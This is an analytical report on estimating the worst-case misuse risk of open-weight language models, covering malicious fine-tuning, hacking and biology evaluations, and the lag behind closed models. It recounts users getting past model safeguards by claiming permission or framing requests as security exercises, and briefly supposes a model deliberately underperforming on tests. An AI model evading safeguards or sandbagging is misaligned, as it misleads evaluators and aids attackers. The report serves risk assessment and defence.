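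OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

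The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is a much better basis for a release decision than a test of the model as shipped, because it estimates what an attacker could turn the model into. But OpenAI's conclusion depends on o3 being below the danger level, a rating the company made itself. The study also used the training methods of mid-2025. People can apply the methods of 2026 and later to the same weights, so a developer can shrink the shortfall before release but can't stop it from growing afterwards.

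A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which would lower its score without widening the error bars.

### From test scores to real harm

Even a perfect score on a test would not establish how much damage a model could do outside it. Hacking tests may overstate the danger. The Last Ones, for example, has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts and a path that its builders included for attackers to find. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one success only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has been given access.

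Ordinary office work shows a similar difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for work at Google, partly because real work is messier than test tasks. An attacker's work is messy too, but these ratios don't apply to it directly, because an attacker may need only one success and doesn't have to satisfy a colleague.

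In biology, there is a gap between answering questions and handling materials. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this gap with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

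About four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling.

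So few people completed the sequence that the trial could have missed a large effect. With groups of this size, AI would have had to more than triple the success rate, from 6.6% without AI to about 22%, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had doubled the rate to 13%, the chance of detecting it would have been little more than a quarter. A doubling in the number of untrained people who can do such work could easily matter to a government deciding whether to allow a release.

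The result still makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent virologists, a fear their biology exam scores might have raised. But the researchers published it in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. At the 2026 pace of releases, three or four new leading open-weight models would appear in that time. A trial able to detect a doubling would need about five times as many participants and would probably take even longer.

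### Which errors does more testing remove?

The errors respond differently to extra work. Suppose testers give a model k attempts at each of n tasks. The typical error in the average score is then roughly:

√(T²/n + R²/(nk) + S²)

Here T measures how much a model's results vary from task to task, R measures how much they vary between attempts at the same task, and S is the error that all the tasks share. More attempts shrink only the middle term and more tasks shrink the first two, though slowly, but neither changes S. To cut the standard error on CTF-Archive from three points to one, CAISI would need nine times as many challenges, or about 2,600.

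If the shared error is five points and the sampling error is three, the total is 5.8. Using nine times as many challenges would reduce it only to 5.1. Testers in that position would do better to spend their time finding out what the model can do with better tools.

Testing by a second institute is most useful when it works differently from the first. CAISI runs its hacking tests in Inspect, a software framework made by AISI, and uses Inspect's standard agent. Agreement between the two institutes is good evidence that neither made a careless mistake, but weaker evidence that both got the most out of the model, because both could miss the same capabilities. Shared errors can also raise scores. Pogorelec reported that GLM-5.3 passed some of Irregular's tests by recalling public code, and any tester who plants flaws in well-known software could get the same inflated result.

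Part of the shared error cancels out when testers compare models. If a low token limit lowers two models' scores by about the same amount, the difference between the scores stays roughly right. AISI checked this by raising its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. But a danger threshold is an absolute level, so none of the shared error cancels out when testers decide whether a model has reached it.

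### Can weaker models show an ability early?

Testers could avoid some of these problems if they could predict from today's models what the next ones will be able to do. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to make such forecasts in 2024. They fine-tuned small models on a task with varying amounts of data and recorded how capable a model had to be, at each amount, to do better than chance. With more data, the ability appeared in weaker models. They then fitted a curve to these results and extended it to zero data to predict when models would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

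In some cases the method correctly predicted the performance of models trained with up to four times as much compute. If a developer quadruples its training compute every year, such a prediction gives about a year's notice, twice the safety margin in the base case. But the researchers validated the method on standard language, knowledge and mathematics tests, not on hacking or laboratory work.

Forecasts from small models may be unreliable in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, later reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes as models grow. They found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. A smooth trend on one set of hacking tasks might therefore not hold on another.

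A forecast based on pre-training compute would also have missed the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which came entirely from post-training. Fine-tuning might have revealed it, because anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights could in principle have tried a smaller version of that post-training in June. Before Z.ai released the next model in August, an institute could have trained GLM-5.2 on exploit-writing, as OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, to learn how much room for improvement remained. The institute would have needed enough hardware to train a 750-billion-parameter model and would have had to keep the resulting model secure.

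## How much notice do closed models give of what open models will do?

As long as closed models stay ahead, every test of a new closed model is also a forecast of what open-weight models will do. Testers need neither access to the open-weight model, which may not exist yet, nor its developer's help.

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this interval the "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that once one developer reaches a capability, the cost of reaching it falls and others follow, so governments would do better to spend the interval preparing than trying to stop the spread. UK AISI also treats the lag between closed and open models as advance notice.

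### The estimates

To estimate the lag between closed and open-weight models in July 2026, AISI found the closed model whose hacking results were closest to those of an open-weight model and counted the months between their releases. This gave a lag of four to seven months. Internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given six to ten months.

CAISI placed 35 models on a single scale, using 16 tests from five equally weighted fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI compared American and Chinese models by country rather than by openness, but the strongest American models are closed and V4 Pro is open-weight.

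For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its general capability index and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly ahead of it. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier version of the analysis that covered January 2023 to October 2025. On Epoch's separate hacking index, Barry put the lag at six to seven months.

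Lyptus Research used METR's approach to measure the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months across 291 tasks. The length of task that models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

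The latest estimate comes from UK AISI's tests on three new simulated networks, where Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot AI opened K3.1 Pro to users four and a half months after that release, and its deadline for releasing the weights was just under five months after it.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Basis of comparison | Lag in months |
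|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, 2023–2025 | General capability index | 3 |
| AISI, internal | Released January–September 2025 | Hacking tests | 6–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January–May 2026 | General capability index | 4 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Leading open models | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 |
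| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated attacks | About 5 |

None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its estimate to anything except hacking.

### Why one model can have four different lags

V4 Pro was two, five or eight months behind the best closed models, depending on who measured it. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months old. On AISI's simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best at hacking even when it was new, so the lag on complete attacks was more than seven months. CAISI estimated the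 lag at eight months.

Much of the difference between DeepSeek's answer and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored close to or above Opus 4.6 on public tests of mathematics and science, with 97% against 92% on one mathematics exam and 90% against 91% on GPQA-Diamond. It was far behind on the two tests with private questions, scoring 44% against 60% on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another language, and 46% against 63% on a test of abstract reasoning.

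Developers can train towards public tests, and the questions can end up in the training data by accident. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it can't have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look bad. Epoch AI cites the same weakness on private tests as a reason its own four-month figure may be too low. Memorised answers don't help an attacker find unknown flaws, so private tests are the better guide to that danger.

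The measured lag also depends on the kind of hacking test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks, where it matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Small differences in reliability add up over that many steps. AISI gives the longer lag less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, but a complete attack is closer to what defenders fear.

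Analysts who agree on the scores can still calculate different lags. Epoch's general index gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, 151.6 points. That puts it between GPT-5 (150.0, released on 7 August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025). K2.6's lag is eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, which it had overtaken, but five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which was still ahead. AISI and CAISI use the first method, and Epoch uses the second.

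Both answers can be right, because closed models also advance in steps. If the danger threshold were 150 points, closed models would have given about eight months' notice of K2.6, but at 151 points they might have given only five.

Epoch also counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one even if its score is somewhat lower. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the data, and the open-weight model has to beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would rise from four months to six, which is halfway to CAISI's estimate.

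These comparisons mostly give open and closed models similar budgets, but attackers have no reason to keep to those limits. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At a rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress, as much as the longest lag in the table. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up the whole lag by buying more. V4 Pro, at least, is cheap enough to make that practical.

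### Is the lag getting shorter?

AISI's estimate of how far open models lag closed ones fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, while Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four. AISI's estimate could have fallen even if open developers weren't catching up in capability. If they stay a fixed distance D behind, the lag is D/g, where g is the rate of progress, so it shrinks when everyone speeds up. Progress 1.5 times as fast would turn a lag of 6–10 months into one of about 4–7.

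Between early 2025 and April 2026, the best closed models' hacking ability did grow about 1.5 times as fast as its trend. Part of that growth came from Mythos Preview, which AISI did not use as a comparison in July, so the agreement is suggestive at best. Still, it matters for planning whether open developers trail by a fixed number of months or by a fixed gap in ability. If the lag is fixed in months, closed models give the same notice however fast AI improves. With a fixed gap in ability, the notice shrinks as progress speeds up, as the usable lead does, and that is when defenders most need it.

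### Did open models repeat the jumps of April 2026?

AISI cautioned that the lag in its July estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, because the closed models it had used for comparison dated from February or earlier.

At first, open models seemed far from matching closed ones at cyberattacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 did much better on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, might explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If K3 learned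 mainly from answers about general knowledge and programming, it would have learned little about writing attacks.

That explanation is unproven, but if it is right, closed developers can lengthen the lag by limiting who can obtain their models' hacking outputs. Those limits would not stop a developer that has its own way of teaching the skill. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws and released the weights in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that models with similar abilities to build attacks "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview on Barry's broader index.

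K3.1 Pro settled most of the remaining doubt by matching Mythos 5, a model slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, on UK AISI's new networks about seven months after the April announcement. Open-weight models took roughly five months to approach the new level of exploit-writing and seven to reach it in complete attacks. Defenders who had ignored AISI's caution and planned on the old lag would have been about right, but one success is weak evidence that the same lag will hold next time.

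K3.1 Pro reached the level of June's best closed model even though Moonshot AI said it had cut hacking data before the release (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Nobody outside the company knows how the model would have scored with that data. The result fits Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements and not from special training.

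### When closed models give no notice

The notice begins only when people outside the laboratory learn what a closed model can do. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the gap between open and closed models may be larger than its index shows. Defenders can't use that extra time if they don't know about it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the public first heard of Mythos Preview two weeks before its announcement, because Anthropic had accidentally leaked a draft blog post. If a company told the government about such models earlier, it would lengthen the notice without slowing anyone down.

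Past lags also leave out the capabilities that open-weight models haven't matched yet. K3.1 Pro did not complete UK AISI's hardest network, presumably Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra had already completed in AISI's tests. That lag can't be included in an average until an open-weight model succeeds. Averages therefore lean towards capabilities that open-weight models matched quickly, and tend to understate how much notice defenders will get, which is safer for defenders than overstating it.

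If an open developer took the lead, closed models would give no notice, because none of them would have shown the capability first. Moonshot AI has come close on general ability. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index at launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. In hacking, however, K3.1 Pro only matched June's closed models, and GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of that level. An open-weight model can therefore lead on a general index while closed models still give months of notice about hacking.

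An open-weight model may already have overtaken closed models on one hacking test, CyberGym. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, according to Z.ai, but did worse than Western models on other security tests. CyberGym scores are near the maximum, so small differences mean little. Still, an open developer that concentrated on one dangerous skill could reach a new level in it first, without leading in any other.

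Harm can also begin during the lag, as soon as a closed model goes on general sale. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around each objection by rewording the request. Anthropic avoided much of this risk with Mythos Preview by giving it only to selected organisations.

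### Is the notice long enough?

The time defenders need is much less certain than the time they have before open-weight models catch up. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". His forecast was close but slightly too long, since GLM-5.3 took less than five months by Z.ai's own measure. Stamos did not estimate how long defenders would need. He said that either the new models will find a huge but finite stock of flaws that people can eventually repair, or each release will expose kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined.

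Commey's illustrative figures show that knowing the exact lag would not be enough to tell whether defenders will probably finish in time, because that also depends on how long they take. If they take about five months on average, and their finishing times follow the same distribution as in Commey's model, they have a 57% chance of finishing within a four-month lag and a 77% chance within seven months. If they take two years on average, the chances are 15% and 25%.

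Defenders used the months after April to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, with $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare. In the same week, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a programme to repair open-source software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that public disclosures of vulnerabilities had spiked by July.

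This work left many flaws that anyone with GLM-5.3's weights could find. In August Z.ai said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. Glasswing's participants didn't necessarily miss these flaws, because they may have examined different software.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix, and developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before then. During this "patch gap", an attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six recent releases of the Firefox browser. It produced a working attack each time, for about $1,000. A user who merely loaded a malicious page could lose files and saved passwords.

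A rush to repair software can therefore help attackers for a while, since every published fix reveals a flaw that most users still have. Shipping the update together with the corrected code would remove much of this danger, and it requires a change of routine more than months of work. Users would still have to install the update. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The companies in Glasswing had Mythos Preview from April, but a hospital benefits only when it updates its machines.

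Uren concluded in June that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. An open model of about that strength, K3.1 Pro, was public by November, but it is too large for any desktop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best closed models' general performance within a year. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a desktop model as strong as Mythos 5 would arrive by about June 2027. Defenders would then have had closer to twelve months' notice than five against attackers who can't afford a data centre.

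## What does a quiet period after a release show?

In October 2026 Nathan Lambert argued that the release of GLM-5.3 had already tested fears about open-weight hacking models. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A rush of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed, and within weeks he was publicly asking whether he had been wrong.

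If a developer releases a model and no harm is apparent, people will count that in favour of releasing the next one. How much it should count depends on how soon harm would have appeared and whether anyone would have noticed it and traced it to that model.

### Lambert's argument and his second thoughts

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reprints his original passage. He wrote that in April people had presented Mythos as a new class of cyber weapon that would destabilise society in the wrong hands, and that this seemed to have been wrong. If Anthropic had accidentally released the weights that month, security incidents would clearly have increased, but he thought the result would have looked like an acceleration and not a step change in risk. He added that those raising the alarm had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that open-weight models would cripple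 digital infrastructure and cause harm on an unprecedented scale, and that on his evidence they were "set up to be wrong".

Some critics replied that nobody in the field had forecast a true disaster, so Lambert went back to check. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Lambert considered the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted "chaos", more reasonable. A quiet month counts against Wiblin's claim but hardly against Anthropic's, which had no date attached.

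By 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his passage but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for what he now expects, an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new era of instability without predicting collapse. He still thinks people are good at muddling through, and he took reports of overstretched security responders as a sign that the system was working.

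Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic share Barry's premise but are more concerned than he is. They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that the model also helps defenders. The premise is only partly right, because GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview on the broader index that Barry used.

Five days before his reconsideration, on a podcast with Florian Brand (*Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*), Lambert (2026) asked what would change the two hosts' minds. Both sides needed to settle that question before the release. Without an agreed list of harms and a deadline, one side can call any month quiet, even one in which the other side cites an incident as proof of harm.

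### Did open-weight models cause Black October?

The two best-known flaws of Black October were in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. They could let an attacker run code on someone else's server. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, reports that security teams at Calif and Wiz found them using two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers set it aside, partly because nobody could find a way to exploit it.

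Details leaked before the fix was ready, and organisations including the Internet Archive took their sites offline until they could install it. Other flaws surfaced the same month. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes one in GitLab, a platform where teams store and manage code. The flaw could let someone run code on a GitLab server without logging in and affected versions going back 12 years.

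Defenders using closed models made most of the discoveries in the PHP episode. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of*, the flaws came to light through OpenAI's programmes for repairing important software, and the maintainers had more than two months to prepare before the public heard. Hashim and colleagues conclude that defenders "just about won the race this time". They also note that attackers now have capable open-weight models, which is a reason to worry about later episodes but does not explain this one.

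Attackers did use the PHP flaws. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that China-linked hackers attacked targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. They may have used an open-weight model, a closed one or none.

The closest documented link between that month's attacks and open-weight models comes from a separate spying campaign. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese hacking group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model to run ARTEX, a framework in which teams of AI agents carry out attacks. From 17 October the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells online access to the models, so the group may never have downloaded the weights.

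Even the size of the campaign is uncertain. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports that, according to CrowdStrike, about 70% of the targets were confirmed or probable victims, which makes about 140. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders did further work inside the networks of nine organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the findings come only from CrowdStrike, with no confirmation cited from a government or a victim.

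CrowdStrike also counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Random variation would rarely produce a rise that large, but stronger closed models, stronger open ones, the spread of free tools such as ARTEX, or security companies looking harder for attacks could all explain it. Black October is therefore weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in either direction, and neither it nor the month of calm before it shows whether Lambert was right about the model.

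### What was possible during the quiet weeks

An experiment by Ament and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the model. They had GLM-5.3 turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, and it broke into six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it had up to 48 hours and only the information an outsider could have had on the release date. Its fastest success took 12 hours.

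That period overlaps with the weeks Lambert described as quiet. Someone with about $1,000 of computing could have done the same with the public weights then, so a lack of capability does not explain the quiet. Either nobody tried, nobody who tried completed the rest of the crime, or somebody succeeded and went unnoticed.

The experiment also shows why capability doesn't immediately lead to harm. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, much of it to build a realistic test environment and do preliminary runs. They spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome without producing a successful attack, though they don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

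Lambert takes the result as support for his view, because a criminal would still have to set up a malicious page and get people to visit it. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI for security at Meta and now runs a security start-up, makes a broader argument in remarks that Hashim and colleagues quote. He argues that the hard part is running a whole criminal operation with limited computing power and without getting caught, and that breaking into a network was never the main bottleneck.

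Both points give more reason to expect a delay between a release and the harm it causes than to expect no harm, because criminals can learn the remaining steps or hire someone who knows them.

### How much should silence change anyone's mind?

Suppose someone puts the chance that a newly published model is dangerous at 30%. If it is dangerous, attackers need ℓ months to prepare before they can do serious harm with it. After that, serious incidents happen at random, averaging λ a month. If it isn't dangerous, there are no serious incidents.

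Until ℓ months have passed, a dangerous model and a harmless one look the same, so silence carries no information. After t months, where t is longer than ℓ, the chance that a dangerous model has still caused no incident is:

S = exp(−λ(t − ℓ))

With a starting probability of danger p, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is dangerous after t quiet months:

pS / (pS + 1 − p)

If λ = 0.2, which is one incident every five months on average, and ℓ = 3, then after eight quiet months S is exp(−1), or 0.37, and the probability of danger has fallen from 30% to about 14%. That is a real reduction, but a one-in-seven chance of having published a dangerous model is still high.

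The calculation assumes that someone notices every incident and traces it to the model. If people notice and trace only a quarter of them, the visible rate drops to 0.05 a month and S rises to 0.78. Eight quiet months then lower the probability only to about 25%.

The table adds the number of newer models that a developer with a two-month release interval would have published by each date.

| Quiet months since release | Newer models published | Probability of danger, all incidents traced | Probability of danger, a quarter traced |
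|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 26% | 29% |
| 6 | 3 | 19% | 27% |
| 8 | 4 | 14% | 25% |
| 12 | 6 | 7% | 21% |
| 24 | 12 | 1% | 13% |

The developer decides on its next model two months after a release, too early to have learned anything from the quiet period. By the time the quiet has lasted long enough to halve the estimate, four more models are public.

When Lambert wrote, GLM-5.3's weights had been out for a little over a month. If attackers need three months to prepare, that is too soon to learn anything from the absence of incidents. Even if attackers needed no preparation and investigators traced every incident, one quiet month at this rate would lower the probability only from 30% to 26%.

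His argument works much better against forecasts of immediate, visible damage. If a dangerous model caused an average of two visible disasters a month from the day of release, one quiet month would cut the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 5%. People who expected open-weight Mythos-level hacking to bring down infrastructure straight away should have changed their minds by October, but those who expected slower or less visible damage had no reason to.

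The same formula gives a deadline for the falsifiable prediction. At the example's rates, the chance that a dangerous model has had no incident traced to it takes 18 months to fall below 5%, or until the end of February 2028 for GLM-5.3. If investigators trace only a quarter of incidents, it takes more than five years.

Nobody knows the true lag, which weakens the inference further. If three months and twelve months are equally likely, eight quiet months lower the probability of danger to 23%, not 14%. If the model is dangerous, the chance that it has the twelve-month lag rises from 50% to 73%. A long quiet period therefore suggests that the model is harmless or that its harm is slow to appear, and a developer with a new model to launch will find the first explanation more convenient.

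### How long misuse has taken to come to light

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. Fourteen months later, in October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts judged that nearly 3,000 of them broke British law.

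People were making fake nude pictures of celebrities with Stable Diffusion within days of its release, and the charity had confirmed its first AI-generated abuse images by the summer of 2023, so offenders did not need 14 months to prepare. Much of the gap was the time it took for somebody to look in the right place, count and publish. Offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where no company could see them. Lambert accepted in Interconnects in April 2026 that open image models were well past a first red line, because they let people make deepfakes of others without their consent.

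The interval was similar for Meta's Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into a tool for processing military intelligence, although Meta's terms forbid military use. Meta had released models of that size in February and July 2023, 11 to 16 months before the researchers described their work in a June 2024 paper. The wider public heard about it five months after the paper. The work became known because the researchers wrote about it, and criminals rarely write about what they do.

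Biological weapons have taken much longer to develop and uncover. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began its biological work in 1990 and sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill, though neighbours complained of a bad smell. Investigators learned of the anthrax attack only after the cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Iraq revived its biological weapons programme in 1985 and had filled bombs and warheads by about the end of 1990. United Nations inspectors arrived in 1991, but the government did not admit that it had made such weapons until 1995.

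AI might shorten the preparation, as people fear, so these intervals are not forecasts. But they show that preparation and discovery can each take years.

Hacking falls between images and biology. Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards within about a week of its release. He added that many of the AI-written exploits then in circulation weren't very good, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. If the group in the ARTEX campaign used DeepSeek V4 Pro, almost six months passed between the model's release and the first attacks that CrowdStrike saw. On that evidence, the three-month lag in the example is not too long.

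### Why downloaded models leave so few traces

A criminal who uses a closed model leaves a record with its developer. The developer may not catch the criminal at the time, but once someone discovers the crime, investigators can search the logs for the criminal's methods, goals and other targets. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that this risk had kept many attackers away from AI agents.

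When an attacker uses a downloaded model, the attacker has those logs. Saxe estimated in June that a criminal could run GLM-5.2 privately on eight high-end Nvidia chips, and he expected a black market in access to such models for people without the hardware. A victim sees the break-in and perhaps the malicious program, but may not be able to tell whether GLM-5.3, a closed model or a person wrote it.

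Use of an open-weight model through a company's service isn't necessarily visible either. Ament and colleagues ran their Firefox attacks through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and described the work in their requests as a security exercise. None of the providers' safeguards reacted, and the model never refused. They say a real attacker's requests would have looked the same apart from that description.

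Investigators therefore depend on attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike could identify the AI model used in the ARTEX campaign because it recovered the agents' transcripts from the server controlling the attacks, which was intermittently open to outsiders. If the attackers had been more careful, CrowdStrike would have known about the 200 targets but not which model was used against them.

People can also notice harm without knowing its cause. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella on restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials noticed the outbreak immediately but suspected careless food handlers. They established that it was deliberate about a year later, after the commune's leader accused some of his followers.

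Attacks that would have happened anyway make tracing harder still. If security companies would otherwise count about 126 AI-agent attacks a month, chance alone would typically move the total by about 11. If a new open-weight model added five attacks a month, they would be too few to stand out from that variation, even if all five were serious. Lambert faced the same problem when news of a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance broke while he was writing his reconsideration. He was reluctant to conclude much from it because thieves were robbing such exchanges long before AI could help them.

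### Which harms show quickly?

Attacks on newly disclosed flaws appear fastest. According to Silcock, attackers were already exploiting the PHP flaws when the fix came out on 21 October, and Corvin reported the breach of the US government-linked network a week later. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes an attempted attack on the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, an operating system project. The project rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab alone had not fixed the underlying flaw. Silcock advises administrators to assume that a working exploit is circulating as soon as a project announces a security fix.

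Even here, CrowdStrike judged on 23 October that practical obstacles would probably prevent immediate, widespread use of the PHP flaws. But defenders at least know when to start watching and what to look for.

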